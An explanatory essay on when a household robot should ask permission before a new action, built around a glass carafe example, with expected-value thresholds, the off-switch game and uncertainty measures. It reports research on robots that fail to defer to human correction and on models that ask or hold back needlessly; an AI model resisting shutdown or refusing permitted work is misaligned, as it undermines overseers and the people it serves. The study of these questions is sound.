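# When a household robot should ask before trying something new, and what asking costs the people it lives with

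## What does it mean for a household robot to ask before trying?

An ask-before-trying protocol is a rule that requires a robot to get a person's answer before it performs certain actions, usually new or risky ones. For example, a robot clearing the table in a shared home has carried plates and tumblers many times but has never handled the glass carafe in front of it. Ana, who owns the robot and works from home, lives with her partner Ben, their nine-year-old, Mia, and Ben's mother, Rosa; a cleaner comes once a week. The robot can pick up the carafe, ask one of these people first, or leave the carafe and clear everything else.

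Lifting the carafe is a novel action, meaning one this robot has not performed before with this object, in this place or around these people. A familiar action can become novel again, as when a robot that has carried the carafe all winter first carries it past a visiting toddler.

A robot that asked about everything would be little use. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, point out that instructing a robot at every step does not scale, and they cite studies of domestic work that describe the ideal helper as someone who sees what needs doing and does it without being told. They also note that after a wrong action, the person has to spend effort undoing or redoing it. If the robot breaks a carafe, for example, someone has to clean up the glass and dry the floor.

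The robots that companies offer for homes do little on their own so far. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News, autumn 2026) reports that the American company 1X is still taking pre-orders for its humanoid NEO, which will arrive with basic autonomy. The company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists opening doors, fetching items and turning off lights as tasks NEO will do on its own, and says remote staff will guide it through chores it does not know. Robots running Figure's Helix 2.5 software completed 56% of trials of tidying, towel-folding and bed-making in 30 unfamiliar homes, but *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* (Gulf News) notes that these are the company's own figures and that the robot is not on sale.

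### The software that chooses and moves

Two kinds of software matter for asking. A language-model planner uses a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, to turn an instruction into steps. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) gives SayCan as an early example. Its language model suggests a suitable action, and the system picks the best match from a list of skills the robot has already learned. Other software then moves the arm.

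*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) frames the planner's choice as a multiple-choice question. For example, someone says "Bring me that soda" when a banana, a packet of chips and a can of Coke are on the counter. The planner writes out three candidate actions, gives each a letter and picks one. In the version that scores every option, the robot asks a person whenever more than one option remains after scoring. It asks before it moves, when the planner has already put the alternatives into words.

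A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. It need not write out any intermediate steps, so a designer who wants it to ask has to add something that detects uncertainty and stops the motion. Some products combine a movement model with a conversational one. According to the repair site iFixit, NEO has a vision-language model called Redwood, built for its humanoid body, and a separate large language model for conversation. In a design like that, the conversational model can phrase a question about the carafe, but it may have no measure of how secure the robot's grip is unless the engineers supply one.

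### The five parts of a protocol

A protocol has to specify what triggers a question, whom the robot asks, what the question contains, what the robot does while it waits or if nobody answers, and what it remembers.

The trigger for asking might be novelty itself or an ask threshold, a level of estimated risk or uncertainty above which the robot asks instead of acting. In either case, the designer must choose what size of action the trigger applies to. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019), a paper on consent between people and robots, observes that getting approval for every motor movement would be a burden. It suggests that joint angles are too fine a level for asking, but that picking up an object is a plausible one. The robot might therefore ask before lifting the carafe but never before bending its elbow. The trigger can also depend on the person's day. In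 *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that ask while assisting someone over time, one prompt gives the language model the hour, a profile of the person, earlier tasks, the robot's guesses at what the person wants, the number of questions so far and a daily budget for questions. Under such a budget, whether the robot asks Ana about the carafe can depend on how often it has already interrupted her.

Ana is the obvious person to ask because she is the owner and is at home. But Rosa may have brought the carafe when she moved in, and Ben may have given the order. Sarathy and colleagues leave it as an open research question who should consent in a given situation and whether the robot should postpone the action if that person is away.

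If Ana is in another room, "May I move this?" doesn't give her enough information. The robot could instead ask, "May I carry the full glass carafe to the kitchen? I have never lifted it," which includes the object, the action and the reason for asking. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes an older technique called inverse semantics, in which the robot predicts how the listener will respond and picks the request most likely to get the action it needs. This favours a longer description when a short one would fit two objects.

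After asking, the robot has to wait for an answer. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of robots' social behaviour in everyday situations, includes a case in which one person has asked for scissors and another picks up the only pair just before the robot reaches them. The robot may ask, propose an order of use or try persuasion, and it should finish the errand once the scissors are free. It fails if it takes them out of the person's hand or waits indefinitely. For the carafe, a sensible default is to carry on with the plates and, if no answer comes, leave the carafe on the table, because asking would not protect people who were out of earshot if the robot took silence for a yes.

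The default is harder to choose once the robot has lifted the carafe. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, warn that late requests can end in unrecoverable failures. They studied robots exploring under a human supervisor, where a stuck robot can usually stand still. In the household, the carafe could slip while the robot waits for Ana to finish her phone call, which is a reason to ask before touching it.

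Whether the robot asks the same question again tomorrow depends on what it remembers of the answer. Ana's yes could cover only this lift, any future lift of this carafe, or all glassware. The last would be a standing permission, which covers a class of actions in advance until it expires or she withdraws it. A refusal can also be temporary. Sarathy and colleagues describe a diner who holds a palm over the wine glass and says "not yet". The robot needs to remember this as a request to wait, because it would never offer again if it stored a no and would be back within a minute if it stored nothing.

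### Permission, help and clarification

"May I carry the carafe to the kitchen?" is a permission request, and the answer allows or forbids the action. "How should I hold it?" and "Could you take this one?" are help requests, and the response supplies knowledge or skill. "Does clearing the table include the carafe?" is a clarifying question about what Ana meant. *PARAssist* (2026) sorts the ambiguities behind clarifying questions by whether they concern the object, the place or direction, or the type of assistance. Here, the robot might not know which of two carafes Ana means, whether it should go to the sideboard or the kitchen, or whether she wants it washed or just moved out of the way.

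The distinction matters in practice because a bare "yes" can give permission but can't supply a missing fact. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models as software agents that handle files, calendars, messages and purchases. In each of its 156 short scenarios, the agent had four possible responses: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. An agent that finds two files called final_report.pdf needs a fact, while an agent about to delete a file for good may need permission even though it has every fact. When a model stopped to ask while carrying out a task, Pochampally replied with a plain go-ahead. That resolved 97.5% of the simple permission questions but worked far less reliably for mixed ones. A household robot would have the same problem if it asked, "Shall I move the carafe, and does it go in the dishwasher?" and Ana called back "Yes, fine" without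 having heard the second half.

A clarifying question can also imply that the action is permitted. If someone orders a robot to destroy a notebook, and there is a green one and a red one, a robot that asks "Which one?" sounds willing to destroy either. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a method with which the robot may instead reply that it can destroy neither because destroying is forbidden, and acknowledges that this reply amounts to rejecting the command. A household robot that asks "Which of Rosa's letters should I throw out?" likewise implies that it is allowed to throw some of them out.

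### Four reasons to ask

The robot may need to ask about the carafe because Ana's wishes are unclear, its skill is doubtful, harm is possible, or it lacks authority. Designers often combine these reasons into one score called uncertainty, but an answer that removes one reason can leave the others in place.

Research on language-model planners usually focuses on unclear wishes. For example, Ana said to clear the table, but the carafe is half full and someone may still want water. Liang and colleagues built test cases that separate this kind of doubt from danger. If a person wants food heated in the microwave and the robot has a metal bowl and a plastic one, the instruction doesn't specify which to use, but only the plastic bowl is safe, so the robot doesn't need to ask. The instruction "Place a metal bowl in the microwave" is unambiguous but dangerous.

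Ana's permission doesn't help if the robot doubts its own skill. If it asks "May I?" when it isn't sure it can lift a glass carafe, she may say yes and it may still drop the carafe. It needs advice, a person to take over, or better sensing. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) presents glassware as the hard part for NEO's hands. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. A classifier using a camera image taken before the attempt identified the cause 36.6% of the time, about what guessing would give. One using force sensors in the wrist and gripper reached 98.6%. As they acknowledge, part of that gap comes from the simulation, whose images don't show weight or friction, whereas a real carafe at least shows its water level. They also studied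 diagnosis after a drop, rather than prediction before one. Still, the result suggests that instead of interrupting Ana, the robot could take a little of the carafe's weight, feel what happens and set it down again.

Possible harm depends on what happens if the action goes wrong and whether anyone can undo it. A robot that drops one object in two hundred can reasonably carry a plastic bowl without asking, but ask before carrying a carafe of hot tea beside Mia. Pochampally paired scenarios in which a file was either moved to a trash folder, recoverable for 30 days, or permanently deleted. Across all the reversibility pairs, making the action irreversible reduced how often models acted by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else. A manufacturer can also block a dangerous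 task instead of having the robot ask. 1X blocks all cooking on NEO at first, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the robot.

A robot can lack the authority to do something even when it has no other doubts about it. Suppose the carafe is Rosa's, chipped and empty, and Ana tells the robot to throw out whatever is broken. The robot understands the order, has dropped things into the bin a thousand times and endangers nobody, but it still has no right to throw the carafe away, however confident it becomes about the movement. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) turns this into explicit rules, such as one that forbids throwing away any object that somebody owns. When a person tells the robot to throw away everything within reach, it spares a wallet if the score for the prohibition, 0.75 in the worked example, exceeds a threshold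 the user has set. The calculation does not include the robot's ability to throw. However, the system allows any action that no rule forbids, so such a robot would throw out the carafe until it had learned the relevant rule.

Formal ownership doesn't quite settle whether consent is needed either. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a janitor in a hospital room with empty takeaway boxes and a greeting card, all belonging to the patient. The janitor can clear the boxes without consent because that is a cleaner's job, but might need consent to clear the card. They add that even asking about the card could be inappropriate.

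*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) summarises an older checklist by Briggs and Scheutz that separates several of these reasons. Before adopting a goal, the robot checks five things: whether it knows how to achieve the goal, whether it is physically able to, whether its other goals and the timing allow it, whether its social role obliges it, and whether the act breaks a normative principle. The robot with Rosa's chipped carafe passes the checks on knowledge and ability but may fail the last two. The checklist does not include unclear wishes, presumably because it assumes the robot has already understood the order.

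People may be more relaxed about authority than the logic suggests. In 12 of Pochampally's pairs, the action and context stayed the same and only the instruction changed, for example from "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" to a request to review the calendar for conflicts. When the instruction didn't cover the action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points. The three human annotators' votes for acting fell much less, from 80.6% to 52.8%, and a majority still favoured going ahead in 8 of the 12 cases. The annotators were computer-science students judging office software, so their votes are weak evidence about Rosa. But Ana might well be pleased to find the carafe in the kitchen, even though she asked only for the table to be wiped.

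### Unneeded and missed questions

A protocol can fail in two ways. An unneeded question is one the robot asks when it would have acted correctly anyway. A missed question is a case where the robot acts without asking and the action goes wrong.

Reducing either missed or unneeded questions usually increases the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose the robot meets 100 new objects in a year and would mishandle 10 of them. With a high ask threshold, it asks about 30 objects, including 7 of the 10, so it asks 23 unneeded questions and misses 3 needed ones. With a lower threshold, it asks about 60, including 9 of the 10, so it asks 51 unneeded questions and misses 1. The lower threshold doubles the ask rate per decision and prevents two accidents, but it interrupts the household unnecessarily 28 more times. The robot could eliminate both errors only if its risk estimates ranked all 10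 mishaps above all 90 harmless cases.

A robot with a given quality of judgement trades needless questions against wrong actions, but better judgement can reduce both. Liang and colleagues measured something close to this. Their overask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the planner is unsure, and their overstep rate is the share of confident choices that are wrong. On 200 written household instructions with an emphasis on safety, an earlier method called KnowNo asked in 77.5% of tasks, with an overask rate of 51.3% and an overstep rate of 35.3%. Their own planner looks up worked explanations of similar cases before it chooses. Its most accurate version asked modestly less often, in 67.5% of tasks, but never when the task was unambiguous. Its overask rate was therefore 0.0%, and its overstep rate was 3.8%.

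These percentages reflect how planners handle unclear wishes and foreseeable danger, but not whether the robot has the skill to carry out the action. A planner that picks the right action counts as correct even if the arm would then drop the carafe. A model's choices on paper also may not match what it does when acting. Every model Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out a task than when it judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

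Pochampally's error rates show a tradeoff between acting too readily and holding back too often, though not between every pair of models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in 20.2% of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 29.0% of those where most would have acted. GPT-5.6 Sol acted wrongly more often (54.8%) but held back wrongly less often (19.4%). GPT-OSS-20B did worse than Sol on both counts, at 58.8% and 25.8%. Jiang and colleagues report that a policy trained on records of past interventions both cut unnecessary alerts and made their robots' exploration more efficient, but those robots had supervisors available to answer.

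A household robot also has no agreed standard for which questions are unneeded. Pochampally's annotators shared a field of study and read the same short texts, but their agreement on whether the agent should just act was only moderate, at 0.543 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ana and Ben could disagree just as easily about whether the robot should ask about the carafe, and then one of them would welcome a question that annoyed the other.

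## When is a question worth the interruption?

To help decide whether the robot should ask about the carafe, Ana and Ben could roughly estimate the expected value of each of its options, which are to act, ask or refrain. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

Let p be the chance that the action goes wrong, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit if it succeeds. Going wrong includes smashing the carafe, but also moving a carafe that someone wanted left on the table. A question has an interruption cost, c, which is what it takes from the person in time, attention and annoyance. The person's answer may also be mistaken, so r is the chance that they stop a bad action and v is the chance that they forbid a good one. The three options are then worth:

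- acting: (1 − p)B − pL
- asking: (1 − p)(1 − v)B − p(1 − r)L − c
- refraining: 0

If the robot asks, it gains the benefit only when the action would succeed and the person allows it. It causes the loss only when the action would go wrong and the person fails to stop it. The household bears c in every case.

Subtracting the value of acting from the value of asking leaves prL − (1 − p)vB − c. That is the loss the person prevents, minus the benefit lost to mistaken refusals, minus the interruption. Asking beats acting when this is above zero, which happens when

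p > (c + vB) / (rL + vB).

Asking must also be better than leaving the carafe alone, which is true when p is below ((1 − v)B − c) / ((1 − v)B + (1 − r)L). If c is larger than (1 − v)B, no value of p meets this condition, so the robot should never ask when the interruption would bother people more than the chore would help them. For example, if Ana would rather have a crooked cushion than an interruption, the robot should either straighten the cushion or leave it, without asking.

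### A mug, a carafe and a gas hob

Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of getting an action wrong (p = 0.05), success is worth 2 points, and asking a question subtracts half a point. Ana stops 90% of bad actions and forbids 5% of good ones. These figures and the losses in the table are illustrative.

| Action | Loss (L) | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of refraining | Asking is best when p is between |
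|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a mug | 5 | 1.65 | 1.28 | 0 | 13% and 58% |
| Carry the carafe | 50 | −0.60 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.3% and 20% |
| Light the gas hob | 5,000 | −248.10 | −23.70 | 0 | 0.013% and 0.28% |

The robot should carry the mug without asking. The expected loss from carrying it is only 0.25 points, so even a perfect check would prevent less loss than the interruption causes. Carrying the carafe without asking has an expected loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the expected benefit of 1.9, and asking cuts that loss to 0.25.

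Asking also greatly reduces the expected loss at the hob, but not enough. Ana would miss one bad action in ten, which leaves an expected loss of 25 points against a benefit of less than 2. She would have to catch about 995 of every 1,000 bad actions before the question was worth asking. Until then the robot should leave the hob alone, and 1X's block on cooking has the same effect.

The robot is equally unsure in all three cases, so no single uncertainty threshold works for all of them. If it had to ask only when p exceeded 10%, it would carry the carafe and light the gas hob without checking first. Lowering the threshold to 1% would make it ask Ana about the mug needlessly, and it would still offer to light the hob.

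The value of r also depends on what the person can judge. Suppose the doubt is about the robot's grip, and Ana would stop only one bad lift in five from her desk. Asking permission to carry the carafe is then worth about −0.7, slightly worse than carrying it without asking and clearly worse than leaving it on the table.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives separate thresholds in this way for robots that take instructions through a language model. The system estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then executes it, asks about it or refuses. Derner sets a loss of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 5 for an ambiguous one, 3 for an impossible one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only possible problem is that the instruction is impossible, the robot executes it when the estimated probability that it is clear exceeds 2/3. That threshold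 rises to 5/6 if the only possible problem is ambiguity, and to 18/19 if it is danger.

Derner's system had an average loss of 0.28 per instruction on 441 written household instructions. Language models that were given the same losses in their prompt and made the decision directly averaged 0.57. The comparison isn't quite even, because Derner's system had learned from 432 labelled household examples and called the model eleven times per decision. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions across the household tests and two other robot settings, but it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for models with a plain prompt. The tests used text, so they don't measure how often a robot arm would have dropped something.

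With Derner's thresholds, unlike in the hob example, raising the loss for unsafe execution makes the system ask more often but never refuse more often, because the loss for asking about an unsafe instruction stays at 2. Derner interprets that 2 as the loss from the question itself plus a one-in-twenty chance that the robot goes ahead once the person confirms. If the loss for unsafe execution were 5,000 and that chance stayed the same, the loss for asking would have to be 251, and the system would refuse much sooner.

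Pathak and Krishna applied similar arithmetic to a robot that has already failed and must choose a repair. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one carries a total penalty of 11, and asking a question adds 3. A simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, asking lowers the expected penalty from 7.0 to 5.4. If it is right 80% of the time, asking raises the expected penalty from 3.0 to 4.8.

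In Pathak and Krishna's example, the robot should ask when its accuracy is below 59%. That threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask. They told six fairly small open models that process images and text what the penalties were, and none adjusted how often it asked accordingly. Three always asked, whatever the penalty, while another asked in 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties, not on the model's confidence.

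### Answers the robot can use again

Some answers are useful more than once. Suppose the robot asks whether Rosa's mug can go in the dishwasher. If the figures for the mug above apply, asking gains 0.13 points each time the robot washes the mug, before subtracting half a point for the interruption. The robot would have to wash the mug at least four times for the question to be worth asking.

This assumes the robot wouldn't find out otherwise. If Rosa would complain after the first wash, the robot would learn from one mistake and asking would save less. An answer about the dishwasher also stays useful longer than an answer about a wet, slippery glass. But if Ana wrongly says yes, the robot will repeat her mistake.

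*Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2007) describes how BusyBody, a program that learns to predict how disruptive it would be to interrupt a computer user, decides when to ask the user for the labelled examples it learns from. Each request is itself an interruption, so the program weighs the disruption of asking now against the long-term benefit of better predictions. *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (2008) describes a field study that compared questions chosen this way with random ones. A household robot would have the same reason to ask more in its first weeks, when each answer has the most future uses.

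### Losses that nobody can undo

An irreversible loss should count for more than the price of the object. If the robot leaves the carafe alone today, it can still ask tomorrow, when Rosa is home. Breaking the carafe would rule out that choice and any future use, so L has to include what the household could have done afterwards.

Small risks of irreversible harm also add up. If each use of the hob carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious fire, a household that used it once a day would have a 31% chance of at least one fire within a year and a 67% chance within three.

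These losses are a particular problem for a robot that learns by trial and error. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable and rely on trying nearly everything. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the product of these chances, so one very low chance makes the whole product low. It can ask a mentor a limited number of questions.

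There is a proof that, in general, any learning algorithm either asks a mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows a pattern that the learner could pick up in a setting without catastrophic risk, the share of rounds in which it asks can fall towards zero over time, and it does almost as well as the mentor. In the basic method, described in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the learner acts by itself in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks in the rest.

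A home only partly meets these conditions. The mentor in the model answers whenever the learner asks, but Ana may be on the phone and unable to answer. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's own behavior, so a robot that copied Ana perfectly would still leave a pan on the heat as often as she does.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or waiting

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, analyzed the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing for LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

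Horvitz assigns a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The expected utility of each option, plotted against the probability that the user wants help, is a straight line. Doing nothing is best at low probabilities and acting is best at high ones. Asking is typically best in between, because a needless question annoys the user less than a needless appointment, but asking is slower than acting when the user does want help. The two thresholds are the points where the line for asking crosses the other two.

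The values of acting, asking and refraining with the carafe are also straight lines, but they run in the opposite direction because p is the chance of failure. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the method to any number of options by choosing the one whose line is highest at each probability. A designer could therefore add a line for emptying the carafe before carrying it, or for testing its weight first.

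The thresholds also depend on the situation. LookOut's threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted action does more harm then. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Ana and Ben could do the same if the robot could identify which of them it was about to disturb.

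Horvitz also recommends doing less when unsure, if the smaller action is more likely to be right. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week. A robot that can't tell whether Ana has finished with the carafe could move it away from the edge of the table, although that still means handling it.

A wrong appointment takes seconds to delete, so LookOut could use just one pair of thresholds for each user. A robot that handles both mugs and gas hobs needs different thresholds for different actions.

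### The off-switch game

Horvitz asked when a program should bother its user. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot that could ignore a person would have a reason to listen. Their robot is designed to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

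Their first theorem assumes that the person always makes the right choice for herself. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her. If she lets the robot continue, the action must be good, and if she switches the robot off, she has prevented a bad one.

This repeats the carafe calculation but assumes a perfect, free answer (r = 1, v = 0 and c = 0). Acting is still worth −0.60 and refraining 0, but asking is now worth 1.90 because the household keeps all the benefit and avoids all the loss.

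The result changes when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler's decision would be weak evidence of whether the car is driving badly.

Their second theorem gives the exact condition when the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is best when

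σ² × E[π′] > |μ| × Pr(C).

Here, E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to say yes as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore more worthwhile when the robot is less certain and when her answers track the action's value more closely, and less worthwhile when the robot has a strong view and she often overrules it.

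In one set of simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what it knew. The researchers warn that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three assumptions behind the original result: that the game happens once, that the person is rational, and that giving feedback doesn't burden her. It shows that small changes to these can produce a robot that doesn't defer. The mug is a harmless example of this. The robot does better by not waiting for an answer once asking takes half a point off the payoff.

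The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and her software assistant knows which system its code was written for. Running old code gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Running new code gains 5 points on the new system but loses 5 on the old one, because it crashes the computer.

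If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best to approve only on the new system, and the average result is 1 point. If it runs old code immediately and waits for permission only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. Old code can do little harm, so running it unchecked loses little.

The assistant in this example can't tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. This is another reason for the household robot to tell Ana why it is asking.

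### Objections to the calculation

The calculation adds up gains and losses for different people. Suppose Rosa owns the mug, while Ana benefits from a clear table and has to answer the question. For Ana, acting is worth 1.90 and asking about 1.31. For Rosa, acting is worth −0.25 and asking −0.025, so she would be best off if the robot left her mug alone. Acting has the higher total only because the calculation lets Ana's convenience offset Rosa's risk.

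In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) say that work on the off-switch problem takes a utilitarian view, and that they may find this restriction problematic. They analyse a person with several aims that don't reduce to one score, and consider a rule that rejects an option only if another is better on every count. This rule avoids an unfair sum of Ana's and Rosa's interests, but a robot that applied it to them couldn't reject acting, asking or refraining, so the rule wouldn't tell it which to do.

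Another reply is to rank some values above others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate scores for deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. It sets their weights so far apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure of deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) names a mathematical tool for this in its title. Under non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lesser good outweighs a greater one.

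In a home, such a ranking could mean that no number of saved interruptions justifies a risk of burning Mia. Taken literally, it would stop the robot from carrying anything near her, because the risk is never exactly zero. A more workable version sets a maximum risk of injury and weighs benefits against drawbacks below it. Derner tried adding a limit on the probability that an instruction was unsafe. This hardly changed the average loss on the household examples used to develop the system (0.252 against 0.251), because the high loss for unsafe actions already made the system cautious.

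The risk p and the loss L are both guesses, but rough guesses are good enough for the carafe. At a 5% risk, asking is the best option for any loss between about 13 and 261 points, so an estimate of 50 could be several times too high or too low without changing the decision. Derner says that the losses in the table express a preference and are not estimates, so the household can set them by how much it would mind a broken carafe. It can't choose the risk in the same way, because that depends on how likely the robot is to drop the carafe.

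For the hob, the guesses are a much bigger problem. Asking is worthwhile there only if p is below 0.28%, and the robot would need more than 1,000 trials without a failure to show that with 95% confidence. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Carey's reply to the off-switch game, argues for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions. For example, the command might depend on one small, verified piece of software working correctly, rather than on all the robot's beliefs being right. A simple block on lighting the gas has the same advantage, because it works even if the robot's estimate of p is badly wrong.

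People can give wrong answers. The calculation allows for this through r and v but treats both as fixed, when r can fall as the robot asks more questions. If Ana caught only half of the bad lifts instead of 90%, the value of asking about the carafe would drop from 1.06 to 0.06, and the question would barely be worth asking.

It also matters whether people are more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume they are, so the person in their model errs mainly when the decision is unimportant. Under their formula, someone who missed one bad carafe lift in ten would practically never miss a dangerous use of the hob, so the robot should ask about the hob after all. But the same person would also forbid nearly half of the good actions worth 2 points, so the formula describes people only roughly. It is most plausible when Ana is standing in the kitchen and can see the pan.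 If she is in another room and hasn't caught the word "gas", she may say yes as readily as she would to a question about a mug.

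## How can a robot tell that an action is beyond what it knows?

The robot can only judge its risk of breaking the carafe indirectly, using measures such as how evenly a planner scores several options or how different the scene is from anything in the training data. Each measure rises with some kinds of trouble but not others.

### Lack of experience and plain chance

Uncertainty is epistemic if it comes from a lack of experience, and aleatoric if more experience wouldn't reduce it. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to a robot's policy, the trained network that turns what the robot perceives into movements. The policy lacks experience where its training demonstrations don't determine which movement is right. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when demonstrators did the same task in several valid ways,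 or when contact between gripper and object turns out differently each time.

The robot's uncertainty about lifting the carafe for the first time is mostly epistemic, so a few demonstrations would reduce it. If wet glass slips from its gripper one time in fifty no matter how much it practises, that remaining risk is aleatoric. The robot also can't learn from lifting practice whether Ana wants the carafe in the kitchen or on the sideboard, but it can find out by asking her once. The robot therefore can't tell from a high uncertainty score whether to ask for a demonstration, a dry cloth or an answer.

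### Spread over the planner's options

The simplest signal comes from a planner that gives each candidate action a probability. The usual measure of how spread out these probabilities are is entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of option i. If the planner gives each of three places for the carafe a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three options, and the robot would ask where to put the carafe. If it gives one place 98% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.11 and the robot would go ahead. KnowNo turns such probabilities into a rule for asking.

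The spread of a robot's probabilities across its options is a good sign that a person's wishes are unclear, but it does not reliably show whether the robot lacks a skill. If Ana says "Take the carafe to the kitchen", that leaves only one sensible option and the entropy falls almost to zero, even if the robot's arm has never lifted glass.

The spread in a VLA's own outputs isn't much better at showing when a robot lacks experience. Keller and colleagues tested several measures of uncertainty on SmolVLA, a small VLA, in ten simulated household tasks. They checked whether the robot failed more often at tasks with higher average uncertainty. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, the entropy of the model's language component scored −0.09. The spread of its sampled movements scored 0.43, mainly because those movements happened to vary more in tasks it hadn't been trained on.

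A designer who can't see a model's probabilities can query it repeatedly and measure how far its answers agree. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using it to predict a person's next action from first-person kitchen video. They ran the model five times on each clip, got ten ranked guesses per run, and compared ways of merging the lists. One method scored each action by how often it ranked above the others. On one dataset, this method put the true action in the top ten 48.7% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a single run.

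The same method had the least reliable confidence in its top guess. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.698, compared with 0.240 for a single run. The top guess was right only about 15% of the time either way. On a second dataset, the errors were 0.638 and 0.250. A robot using this method to guess whether Ana is about to reach for the carafe would have the right answer on its list more often, but its confidence in its top guess would be less accurate. Du and colleagues used one lightweight model and only simulated the decision to act or hold back, so a household robot's figures would differ. Still, a designer can't assume that a method that ranks guesses better also improves the confidence score used to decide when the robot should ask.

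### Disagreement and distance from the training data

A designer can train several copies of a robot's policy separately and compare their movements to detect inexperience. The copies should agree where there were many demonstrations. With a new carafe, one copy may reach for the neck and another for the body, and the robot can treat that difference as a reason to ask. In Keller and colleagues' test, the best score from this method was 0.75, using two copies.

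They obtained 0.77 from a single policy by measuring how far its internal representation of a scene lies from those of its training scenes. If there were only one training example, at distance d, the score would be

1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²) / (1 + λ),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance and λ is a small allowance for noise. The score is close to 0 for a scene the robot has trained on and close to 1 for one unlike anything in its training. The full version does this for all the examples together. It needed 0.8 minutes of processor time to score 500 starting situations, while the comparison of two copies needed 38.8. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids the second copy in another way, by slightly altering the parameters of one model and measuring how much its actions change.

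However, counting the demonstrations of each task scored 0.82. The more elaborate scores mostly reflected which tasks the robot had trained on. That is useful in a home, where nobody has a count for a new task, but Ana's robot also needs to know which of tonight's carafe lifts is the dangerous one. Within a task, the distance scores ranked a start that led to failure above one that led to success 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chance was part of the problem, since repeated runs from an identical start often ended differently.

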